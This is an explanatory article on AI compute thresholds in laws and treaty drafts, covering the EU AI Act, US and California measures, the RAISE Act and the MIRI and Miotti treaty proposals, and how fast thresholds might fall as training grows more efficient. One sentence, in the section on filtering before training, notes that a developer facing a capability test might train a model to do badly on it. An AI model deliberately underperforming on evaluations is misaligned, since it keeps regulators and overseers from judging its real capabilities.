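# Lowering AI compute thresholds on a schedule tied to measured algorithmic progress

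## What is a compute threshold, and why would anyone lower it every year?

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, written into a law or a proposed treaty, above which the developer of an AI model faces extra duties or a ban. It applies to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out while training the model. Governments began to use such thresholds in 2023 because they wanted to single out the most powerful general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, and had no agreed test of how dangerous a model is. The threshold stays fixed until somebody changes it, but researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. A threshold that covered models of a certain capability in one year may therefore no longer cover equally capable models a few years later. For this reason, some people have proposed lowering the threshold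 every year, at a pace tied to how fast training is becoming more efficient.

Engineers count these operations in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s measures a chip's speed in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would then be the car's speed. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) put the peak speed of an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, at 300 trillion operations per second, and assume that a training run achieves half of that. At this rate, one chip performs about 9 × 10^19 operations in a week, and a developer would need about 110,000 chips to reach 10^25 operations in the same time.

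The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Article 51 of its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than that has "high impact capabilities", and developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks they pose to society. In the United States the usual figure is 10^26. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used it from 2023 until President Trump revoked the order in 2025, and California's SB 53 now uses it to define a frontier model, as the National Law Review explains.

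### A filter that works before training

Regulators count operations because more training compute tends to produce a more capable model, which can do more damage if somebody misuses it or it behaves in ways its developer did not intend. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, describes the threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny. In a fuller paper the same year, Heim and Koessler explain that compute correlates with a model's loss (the error in its predictions), loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but that each correlation is imperfect. They therefore want the threshold to serve only as an "initial filter". Only developers above it would report to the regulator, test the model and assess its risks, and the results would determine which safeguards the model needs. The EU already filters websites in much the same way. An online platform with 45 million monthly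 users in the Union counts as "very large" and has to assess the systemic risks it creates.

The main reason to use training compute, a crude measure, instead of testing models directly is that a developer can work it out from its plans, before there is a model to test. The European Commission offers two formulas. One multiplies the number of chips, the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. The other uses the model's design: for a standard large language model, C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold. The Commission expects developers to make the estimate before the main training run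 starts, and to notify it within two weeks if the run will exceed the threshold. It accepts an error of up to 30%, which is small next to a yearly cut in the threshold of half or more. An early warning also lets the developer protect the model against theft while it is still training.

Outsiders can check the figure too. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so their records show roughly how many operations a customer could have run, without revealing the model's design or data. A developer that evades the threshold by training with less compute gets a weaker model, at least with a given set of methods, whereas one facing a capability test might teach the model to do badly on the test and lose nothing. Because compute costs money, universities and small firms stay below a high threshold. Heim and Koessler estimate chip costs of about $7 million for a 10^25 run and about $70 million for a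 10^26 run, using what they call a rather optimistic rental price.

There is no agreed standard for which computation to count. The AI Act counts all computation meant to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model acquires its general abilities, because otherwise a developer might have to report again for every fine-tuned version. The same 10^25 threshold is therefore slightly stricter under the AI Act's count.

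### How the same number comes to cover less

Methods change, though. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. The name is a little misleading, because better data and better post-training (the tuning that follows the main training run) also count towards it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, prefers the term "software progress" and thinks that much of the gain comes from data. It gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025, which took the same amount of training compute. Any compute threshold would treat them alike, even though the newer one does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

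The annual efficiency factor, g, measures the speed of this progress. It is the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability shrinks in a year. If g is 3, a capability that took 9 × 10^25 FLOP last year takes 3 × 10^25 now.

The same progress lets a developer with a constant budget get more capability from each operation. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training compute by the efficiency gained since a base year. At g = 3, a run of 10^25 FLOP in 2026 has an effective compute of 9 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024 terms. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the calculation to adjusting prices for inflation.

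The rate of algorithmic progress depends on whose progress one measures. Suppose one laboratory uses 10^26 FLOP to train the first model that can do some difficult task. A year later a rival matches it with 10^25 FLOP, partly by training a smaller model on the first model's outputs, a technique called distillation. This tenfold fall in the compute a newcomer needs for the task is catch-up progress. The first laboratory has no better model to learn from, so it has to improve its own methods. If those improvements let it do with 10^26 FLOP what would have taken 3 × 10^26 the year before, frontier progress that year is threefold.

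The numbers in that example are invented, but the gap can be large in practice. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT for about 3% of the training compute. It also points out that distillation does not raise the best capability a developer can reach with its largest budget. Counting rules can widen the gap. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the developer of a distilled model need not include the compute used to train the larger "parent" model, so the distilled model's official total is lower than the compute it took to produce.

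If a threshold stays at 10^26 FLOP while g is 3, then after one year a developer that keeps just under it can build what used to take 3 × 10^26 FLOP. That rises to 9 × 10^26 after two years and about 8 × 10^27 after four. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing the most advanced models, warns that developers could avoid certification this way for models with dangerous capabilities. The consequence is more serious for an outright ban. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers an international agreement that prohibits training above a set amount of compute, and concludes that the limit must come down once a catastrophically dangerous model can be trained beneath it.

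### The basic rule

The simplest remedy is to divide the threshold by g every year:

T(n) = T(0) / g^n

Here T(0) is the starting threshold and T(n) is the threshold n years later. Some researchers state the speed of progress as a halving time, the time it takes for the compute needed for a fixed capability to fall by half. The halving time in months is h = 12 × ln 2 / ln g, where ln is the natural logarithm. Equivalently, g = 2^(12/h), so a halving time of nine months means a g of about 2.5.

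A fall from 10^26 to 10^24 is a hundredfold cut, and takes ln 100 / ln g years.

| Annual efficiency factor (g) | Halving time | Threshold after 1 year | Threshold after 3 years | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 6.6 years |
| 3 | 7.6 months | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.2 years |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 10^25 | 10^23 | 2 years |

At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about $700,000 in chips, which a start-up could easily afford. A law that at first covered only a handful of very rich companies would reach runs of that size in two years or in nearly seven, depending on g. Epoch AI's best guess for g is about 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, so all three rows are plausible.

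A law that lowers the threshold once a year follows the formula in steps, so the threshold is almost g times too high just before each cut. That may be tolerable if g is 2. If g is 10, a training run just under the threshold in December can produce a model as capable as one that would have needed ten times as much compute in January. More frequent cuts would shrink this error but give developers a less stable number to plan around.

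The rule keeps the threshold constant in terms of effective compute. A law could do the same by setting a fixed threshold in effective compute and asking each developer to convert its own training run into base-year terms. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using effective compute, partly because a developer cannot know its model's efficiency until it has trained and tested the model. A falling threshold avoids this problem, since the developer still counts plain operations and can compare them with a published threshold before training starts. Another of their objections still applies, because someone has to choose the performance measure used to judge efficiency, and test loss and practical benchmarks can give different answers.

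### What the cuts are meant to hold constant

Dividing by g makes sense if the law's purpose is to keep covering the same capability. If a model that could help an amateur build a biological weapon took 10^26 FLOP to train when the law passed, and takes 10^25 now, the threshold should now be 10^25. Heim and Koessler agree that cuts at the pace of algorithmic progress would keep the threshold at a given level of capability. They doubt that this is always the right aim, because the harm a capability can do also depends on conditions outside the model. Software companies might use the same models to find and repair the flaws that attackers look for, or public institutions might get better at coping with misuse. The threshold could then fall more slowly, stay the same or even rise without increasing the danger.

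For this reason, they call the pace of algorithmic progress an upper limit on how fast the threshold may need to fall. That seems too strong, because the limit holds only if society's defences at least keep pace with threats. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that the number of malicious users could grow and that AI could help attackers more than defenders. In either case, a given capability would become more dangerous over time, and a threshold meant to track risk would have to fall faster than algorithms improve.

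Lowering the threshold to fully match g also has a drawback. Each cut brings in smaller developers, who are less able to handle the paperwork, and gives the regulator more models to review. Heim and Koessler regard this as a dilemma, because the same progress is a reason to lower the threshold to limit risk and a reason to raise it to limit the burden. Cheaper hardware adds to the burden. They cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years, so more firms can afford a training run of any given size. But cheaper chips don't change what a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can do, so g should not include hardware prices.

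A threshold meant to pick out only the current leading models would rise rather than fall, because the largest training runs keep growing. The AI Act leans towards this purpose, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the European Commission does not interpret that as a fixed level.

### Revision by regulators or by rule

Heim and Koessler distinguish two ways of keeping a threshold up to date. A law can state a fixed value and give a regulator the task of revising it, which is what the AI Act does and what Executive Order 14110 did. Alternatively, it can state a "dynamic" value that moves automatically according to a rule. Their own example of such a rule is a threshold tied to whichever model has used the most compute so far, or set at a tenth of that amount. This would rise over time. A threshold divided by g each year is a rule of the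 same type with a different input, and it falls. (Usage varies: *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also calls a threshold dynamic when a regulator merely has the power to change it.)

The two approaches differ most when nobody acts. If revision depends on a regulator who is short of staff or under pressure from industry, the old threshold stays in force and covers less each year. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that slow updating has made legal definitions of other emerging technologies useless or even counterproductive. Under an automatic rule, the threshold falls anyway, even if g was wrong from the start or the newly covered models have proved harmless. Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should be free to change even a dynamic threshold as they learn which models are risky.

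## What do existing laws say about lowering compute thresholds?

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act each set a compute threshold, but none includes a formula for lowering it, so officials or legislators have to decide on every change. In 2024, an early version of another California bill, SB 1047, came closer to an automatic rule. It would have covered any model expected to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024, however little compute the newer model used. Legislators dropped this clause within months, and the governor later vetoed the bill.

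### The EU: a duty to update, without a date

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The article gives algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as examples of developments that could call for a change, but it sets no formula or deadline. In an FAQ on the Act, the European Commission (2025) describes a duty to review the list of high-risk uses of AI every year, but lists the compute threshold only among the things it has the power to change.

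The article also does not specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. That depends on whether the threshold is meant to keep covering the same capability or to pick out the current leading models. The phrase "state of the art" suggests the latter, as does the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a Q&A from early 2025. The Commission says there that it may update the threshold so that it "continues to single out the most advanced models", and that it could do this by adjusting the number or adding further thresholds. It is drawing on research by the EU's Joint Research Centre. It also expects the set of models that count as risky to change as society adapts to more advanced AI, which is close to Heim and Koessler's argument that a given capability can become less dangerous over time.

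Political pressure has mostly been to raise the AI Act's threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), a journalist at the regulatory news service MLex, reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, also supported a revision and a way for developers to contest their classification. So although the Act names algorithmic improvements as a ground for amendment, a revision could well set the threshold higher than those improvements alone would justify.

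To change the threshold, the European Commission adopts a delegated act, a regulation that amends details of a law without the full legislative procedure. According to its *Article 97* page, the Commission first consults experts from every member state, then notifies the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit. Either body can block the change within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. In six months, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of about 1.7 if g is 3, and by a factor of more than 3 if g is 10. A cut that was the right size when the Commission adopted it could therefore be too small by the time it took effect, so the Commission would have to base the cut on the compute it expects to be needed at that later date.

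The Commission's power runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either can revoke it at any time. It is less clear whether the Commission could schedule a series of cuts in a single delegated act. The power to "amend the thresholds" might cover replacing a number with a formula, but the words "when necessary" suggest that the Commission must assess the need for each cut separately.

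By the summer of 2026, the Commission had not changed the threshold. It is still 10^25 in Article 51 of the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, which is current to 27 July 2026. That text marks every passage changed by the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of the European Parliament and Council of the European Union that simplified parts of the Act, and Article 51 has no such mark. The Omnibus amended Article 97 to add powers over other matters, but it did not change the rules for revising the compute threshold. This fits Bertuzzi's report a year earlier that the Commission preferred to keep the threshold apart from the wider simplification of EU digital rules, since it could revise the number itself.

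An internal Commission note from February listed a review of the compute threshold among its 2026 priorities but moved work on the criteria for systemic risk down the list (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act* that the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. Tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months.

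The Act also lets the Commission designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models (Article 51(1)). The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, and it can consider test results, the number of users and the model's access to tools. This makes an outdated threshold less harmful, because the Commission can still designate an unusually efficient model. But it must first find and assess the model. If many small developers reached the same capability at once, the Commission would need a decision for each of their models, whereas a lower threshold would apply to all of them before they started training.

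### The US executive order: an update "as needed"

In the United States, Section 4.2(b) of Executive Order 14110 required the Secretary of Commerce to define which models developers had to report to the government, and to update that definition "as needed on a regular basis". The Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence were to advise. The 10^26 threshold was a default that would apply until the Secretary set another. Models trained mainly on biological sequence data had a lower default of 10^23.

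The order gave the Secretary more freedom than Article 51(3) gives the Commission. It did not mention algorithmic progress or any other ground for a change, and the Secretary could raise or lower the threshold without Congress's consent. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule that kept the threshold at 10^26. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule became final, so nobody used the update clause to lower the threshold.

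### SB 1047: a threshold tied to performance

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 began with the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to rule out "hazardous capabilities", such as helping to build a biological weapon, or to put safeguards in place before training. Wiener chose the number because no training run had yet reached it. The biggest models so far had used about 10^25 FLOP, according to a statement by Wiener quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill for an April hearing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024).

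The bill included a second test because more efficient training would soon make this number outdated. It also covered a model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" as a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024. Developers would compare the two on benchmarks "commonly used" to measure the general performance of leading models. The committee said the goal was to keep covering models powerful enough to cause critical harm as the appropriate metrics changed.

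The clause would have had the same effect as dividing the threshold by g every year, without anyone having to calculate g. If g is 3, a developer in 2026 could match the 2024 model with about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the clause would have covered a run of that size. If g is 10, it would have covered runs as small as 10^24 FLOP. If progress had stopped, the threshold would have stayed where it was without any action by the legislature.

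The threshold could fall only because the clause included the words "in 2024". Without them, the clause would have compared a new model with whatever 10^26 FLOP could achieve at the time. The same words appeared in the bill's plain compute test, where an earlier edit had left them in by mistake, and Wiener agreed to delete them there.

A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that there was "little to no certainty" about what the definition meant in practice. It also argued that such thresholds would be obsolete within a year and that model size was a poor measure of risk because a small model could be more dangerous than a large one. The objection about obsolescence applies less to a clause designed to keep up with progress than to a fixed number. The objection about certainty was much stronger, and the committee shared it, asking in its analysis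 who would determine which benchmarks were commonly used. Wiener promised to make it clearer which models the bill would cover in future.

Better drafting could have settled which benchmarks to use, for instance by naming them or letting an agency publish a list. The reference point would have been harder to set because, by Wiener's account, nobody had yet trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, so there were no benchmark scores to compare with. Developers would have had to estimate such a model's scores from the trend in smaller models. Wiener acknowledged that average performance rises predictably with compute but that performance on individual tasks is less predictable. Two honest developers could therefore have put the 2024 standard at different levels.

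The uncertainty also mattered because the duties began before training. A firm planning a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have needed to know in advance whether its methods were good enough to bring the model under the law. To show that a covered model was safe, a developer had to certify this to a new state body under penalty of perjury. Civil penalties could reach 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and 30% for later violations.

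The similar-performance clause would have been even harder for cloud companies to apply. The bill would have required them to check the identity of customers who used enough computing resources to train a covered model. That is easy with a fixed number, but under the clause the amount would have depended on the customer's algorithms and data, which the cloud company normally can't see. With a published index, everyone could have looked up the same number.

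### From performance to an agency and a price

The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1, but the similar-performance clause had been removed by 18 June 2024, when the bill came before an Assembly committee. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) describes the two numerical tests that replaced it. A model had to be trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that compute had to cost more than $100 million at the average market price of cloud computing when training began. A developer could work out both figures from its plans.

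The committee's amendments would have made a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division, responsible for updating the compute threshold. By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, the Division would issue regulations to make the definition of a covered model reflect "technological developments, scientific literature, and widely-accepted national and international standards". The definition also had to cover the models that posed the greatest risk of enabling critical harm. The Division would set a separate threshold, initially 3 × 10^25, for developers who fine-tuned a covered model. It could have raised or lowered either threshold. A five-member board would supervise the Division, with one seat each for the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, and two members chosen by leaders of the legislature.

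The cost test would have kept this provision from working as a regular way to lower the threshold in line with algorithmic progress. Only the legislature could change the $100 million figure, a point the committee stressed to reassure critics. At the chip prices that Heim and Koessler use, $100 million pays for about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The Division could have cut the compute threshold to 10^25 or even 10^24 without covering any additional models trained from scratch, because a run of that size costs far less than $100 million. Higher cloud prices would have left it a little more room, but not enough for repeated cuts.

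The cost test would also have become more lenient over time. If the computation that a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, $100 million would pay for about 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP after 4.2 years. With g at 3, a developer who always spent just under $100 million could have increased its effective compute about fourfold every year without ever coming under the law. The final version of the bill added an automatic yearly inflation adjustment, which would have raised the dollar threshold.

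SB 1047 included the cost test because many opponents feared that the bill would reach start-ups and universities. The test guaranteed that it would not, but it also meant that the bill would stop covering new models with a dangerous capability once developers could train them for less than $100 million.

The legislature passed the bill in August 2024. By then, amendments had removed the Frontier Model Division and given the yearly update to the state's Government Operations Agency, but kept the cost test. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, he argued that a law confined to the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The similar-performance clause would have partly addressed this objection by covering cheaper models as they caught up with the 2024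 standard, though not a specialised model that was dangerous in one field and did poorly on general benchmarks.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025 with a weaker yearly review than the one in SB 1047. From 1 January 2027, the California Department of Technology must assess each year whether the definition of a frontier model, including the 10^26 figure, still reflects technological developments, scientific literature and accepted standards. The wording is almost the same as in SB 1047, but the department can only recommend changes, including a higher or lower number, and the legislature would have to pass a new law to make them.

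The law also says the department should prefer definitions that let developers know before training whether they are covered, that are simple to apply, and that outsiders can verify. SB 1047's similar-performance clause would do badly on all three criteria. The department could recommend a threshold that falls according to a published table and stay within its instructions, because such a threshold would meet the criteria well.

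SB 53 has no cost test for frontier models, so a lower compute threshold would cover more developers. However, its heaviest duties apply only to developers whose yearly revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, is above $500 million. If the threshold fell far enough, a small firm that trained an efficient and dangerous model would come under the law's basic duties but would not have to publish a full safety framework.

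The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models distilled from these models, if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The distillation test partly addressed catch-up progress, because a developer could not escape the law just by copying a large model's abilities into a cheaper one. It did not cover a developer who reached the same performance independently with better algorithms.

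Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The amendments create an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will report every year on the developers it oversees. Its reports could draw attention to a threshold that no longer covers the right models. But the 10^26 threshold is part of the statute's definition, which ordinarily only the legislature can change, and the act has no formula for lowering it.

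### Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, uses the same number. It would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition of the covered systems by rule, but the bill does not tie that definition to algorithmic progress or set a schedule for lowering the threshold.

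That makes seven provisions, counting the early and later versions of SB 1047 separately. Only one, the similar-performance clause, would have lowered the threshold by rule, and it never became law. Under the other six, lowering the threshold depends on a decision by an official, an agency or a legislature.

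## Who has proposed thresholds that fall over time, and on what terms?

Since 2023, treaty drafts, open letters and forum posts have called for compute thresholds that fall as algorithms improve, but few specify a rate. One exception, a comment on an internet forum, proposed halving the threshold every year. Most of the others leave the size of each cut to a future conference or agency. The most detailed of these, a draft agreement from 2025, would also restrict research on better algorithms so that the threshold would not have to fall as quickly.

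### Ceilings with no stated rate

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of AI more capable than humans, made an early call for a falling threshold in a March 2023 article for TIME. He argued that building superhuman AI with anything like current methods would most likely kill everyone on Earth. He called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would set a ceiling on training compute, then "move it downward over the coming years" as training algorithms became more efficient.

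Yudkowsky gave no starting level or rate and left the details to "immediate multinational agreements". The lack of a number matters more here than in a reporting law, because he wanted countries to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In a note added two days later, he wrote that governments should make clear well in advance what would lead them to use military force. Giving that warning is harder if the ceiling falls by unannounced amounts. With a published schedule, every government would know years ahead which training runs would become illegal.

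An open letter, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, calls for global compute thresholds with "a procedure to lower these over time" as algorithms improve. Its core components include an international commission to monitor compliance, but they don't specify how fast the thresholds should fall.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets out a full treaty under which states would ban the development, possession and use of AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP. A later review, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), credits both Miotti and Wasil with proposing that level. Between a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP and the Moratorium Threshold, developers would have to show that they were following safety rules, such as outside audits and risk assessments. At Heim and Koessler's chip prices, a run of 10^21 FLOP costs about $700,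 so the lower threshold would have covered very small projects from the start.

According to the treaty's summary, both thresholds "will need to be lowered over time". The articles are weaker. States would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the Moratorium Threshold, and they would acknowledge that dangerous AI will take less compute as algorithms improve and people discover new ways of prompting models. But they would commit only to updating the thresholds, so they could meet every year and change nothing without breaking the treaty. Eventually a new international agency would take over adjusting both thresholds. It could also lift the ban if it found compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely.

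The treaty bans possession as well as training and has no exception for older models, so lowering the threshold would affect models that already exist. If the states lowered the Moratorium Threshold from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a company that had lawfully trained a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP the year before would now own a prohibited system. If the company had let the public download the model, governments would have little hope of enforcing the new threshold against everyone who had a copy.

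Miotti's *Taking control* (2023), a report aimed at the UK's AI Safety Summit, proposes an international laboratory, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), that would set the threshold and change it as new techniques made models more powerful at a given level of compute. Miotti recommended starting at 10^24 FLOP, around the size of ChatGPT, and argued that the vast majority of AI development needed far less. MAGIC would also be the only organisation allowed to train above the threshold, so each cut would extend its monopoly. The report gives no formula limiting the size of those cuts.

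### Halving the threshold every year

The suggestion of a yearly halving came up in a discussion of American legislation. In 2023 the Center for AI Policy, a new advocacy group in Washington, announced on a forum that it wanted a federal authority to license the most advanced AI models. Its draft definition covered models that scored above 70% on MMLU or were trained on more than a trillion tokens. Critics pointed out that this would include nearly every open model of the previous six months. The group replied that it needed a broad legal definition to be sure of covering any model that might be catastrophic, and that it could raise the thresholds before the law passed.

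One commenter argued that the law would have to cover many developers before long, whatever definition the group chose. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, with GPT-4's training methods as the baseline. If algorithms become twice as efficient every year, they improve by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024, in ten years. The effective compute of a run of 10^24 FLOP is then:

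10^24 × 2^10 ≈ 1.02 × 10^27

A developer could therefore reach the danger level with about a thousandth of the original compute. The commenter expected the proposal to affect most people working with generative AI within five to ten years, and thought this was more or less unavoidable. The commenter thought the best approach would be a threshold in FLOP or dollars that fell steadily at "a conservative rate", such as by half each year.

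This was a passing suggestion, with no starting level and no procedure for correcting the rate, but it specifies the speed of the cuts more precisely than any of the treaty texts do. "Conservative" must mean slow here, since a cautious regulator would want faster cuts. If g is 3 instead of 2, a run of 10^24 FLOP would be enough to reach the danger level after 6.3 years, and if g is 10, after only three. A threshold that started at 10^27 FLOP and halved each year would still be above 10^26 after three years, which is more than a hundred times too high if g is 10.

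Because hardware improves, a threshold set in dollars also has to fall faster than one set in FLOP to reduce the permitted compute by the same amount. At the rate Heim and Koessler cite, a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computation each year. If a law halved a dollar threshold annually, the compute a developer could use without crossing it would fall by a factor of only about 1.4 each year. To halve the permitted compute, the law would have to divide the dollar figure by about 2.8.

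Two other people in the discussion suggested related ideas without giving a rate. One wanted to replace most of the group's criteria with a training cost of more than $10 million, a figure that would be lowered each year if necessary. The other objected that better chips and algorithms would keep making training cheaper, and proposed a threshold in effective compute instead.

### Adjusting the threshold for each developer's methods

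After President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a forum post suggested making its reporting threshold "efficiency-adjustable". Regulators would estimate how much compute a developer using standard methods needs to reach a worrying level of capability, say 10^26 FLOP. A company using those methods would have to report any run above that figure, and a company with better methods would also have to report if it reached the same capability with less compute. The proposal was a response to an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, which makes g about 2.8.

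The rule would not need to specify this rate, because the threshold would fall for each company as its own methods improved. SB 1047's similar-performance clause worked similarly. The author acknowledged that regulators would find it hard to predict how much compute each capability requires and to agree on a baseline. They would also have to revise the baseline whenever advanced methods became standard.

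A commenter replied that complicated rules are harder to enforce. If a threshold only decides who reports to regulators, the commenter argued, it should apply to the most powerful models at any given time, and a simple number is good enough for that. That works for a law meant to follow the frontier, but not for one meant to keep covering the same capability. The commenter also doubted that a threshold could enforce a long pause in AI development, because without restrictions on chip production it could do little more than slow progress.

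### A ban that also restricts research

MIRI's Technical Governance Team has designed an agreement for a pause of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it can be built safely. The paper defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The coalition would track new chips from the factory and require owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a monitored facility.

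The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to submit its code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site. Smaller runs would need no approval. People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, but could not use more than 10^23 FLOP to train them further. Allowing continued use avoids the problem with Miotti's ban on possession, and Scher and colleagues consider it the only practical option for models that the public can already download.

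The 10^24 threshold is below the training compute of several strong models from 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24. It is set this low partly because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would require, and partly to leave a margin for algorithmic progress. In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, MIRI assumes that the agreement would take effect one to two years later. If g is 3, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then match one of 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 with the older methods, which is about the size of DeepSeek-R1. If g is 10, it would match one of 10^25 to 10^26, and the margin would be gone. MIRI uses the threefold estimate but adds that progress appears much faster in more recent data.

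Miotti had proposed the same threshold of 10^24 FLOP in a draft treaty two years earlier, in 2023. If that treaty had come into force at once and its members had divided the threshold by 3 each year, the ban would have applied from about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP by 2025. If they had divided it by 10 each year, the ban would have applied from 10^22 FLOP, where MIRI's draft only begins to require monitoring. So although both drafts set the same initial threshold for a ban, MIRI's permits considerably more capable models.

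#### Who could lower MIRI's thresholds

The agreement has no schedule for lowering the thresholds. A Coalition Technical Body would propose changes, and an Executive Council, at first consisting of only the United States and China, would oversee that body. Either country could veto a change. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately, but the cut would expire after thirty days unless both countries approved it through the Council.

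*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same FLOP limits but different decision-makers. An International Superintelligence Agency would have a 15-member council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. Here too, the head of the agency could make an emergency cut for thirty days. If the council then failed to reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of those voting could keep the cut in force. With a quorum of ten, six votes could be enough, and neither the United States nor China would have a veto. This would make it easier to lower the threshold, though both countries might be less willing to join.

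The technical body in the MIRI agreement would monitor training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and test the resulting models to judge whether a change was needed. Unexpectedly good results would suggest that algorithms were still improving. But developers could use only approved techniques in these runs, so the tests would reveal little about methods developed in secret.

#### Slowing the progress itself

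MIRI also proposes restricting research to stop most algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues admit that this is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they think a limit on compute can't work for long without it. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the coalition would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips to prevent the same capability. A limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and below a single chip in just over two and a half. Eventually ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to train dangerous models. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

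They also worry about sudden jumps in algorithmic progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, which is nearly two years of progress at a g of 3. A threshold that fell by a third or a half each year would be badly out of date after such a discovery. A different approach to AI might need so little compute that no practical threshold could cover it.

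The treaty version on the book's website lists the research that governments would restrict. It includes:

- better training methods, if they would make frontier models more capable or more efficient;
- ways to spread training over many locations or run it on consumer hardware;
- approaches to AI other than machine learning;
- better AI chips and better ways of making them.

The agency would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under supervision. A ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing the research. Inspectors could interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues believe this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They would allow narrow uses such as self-driving cars, and want the restrictions to do little damage outside AI.

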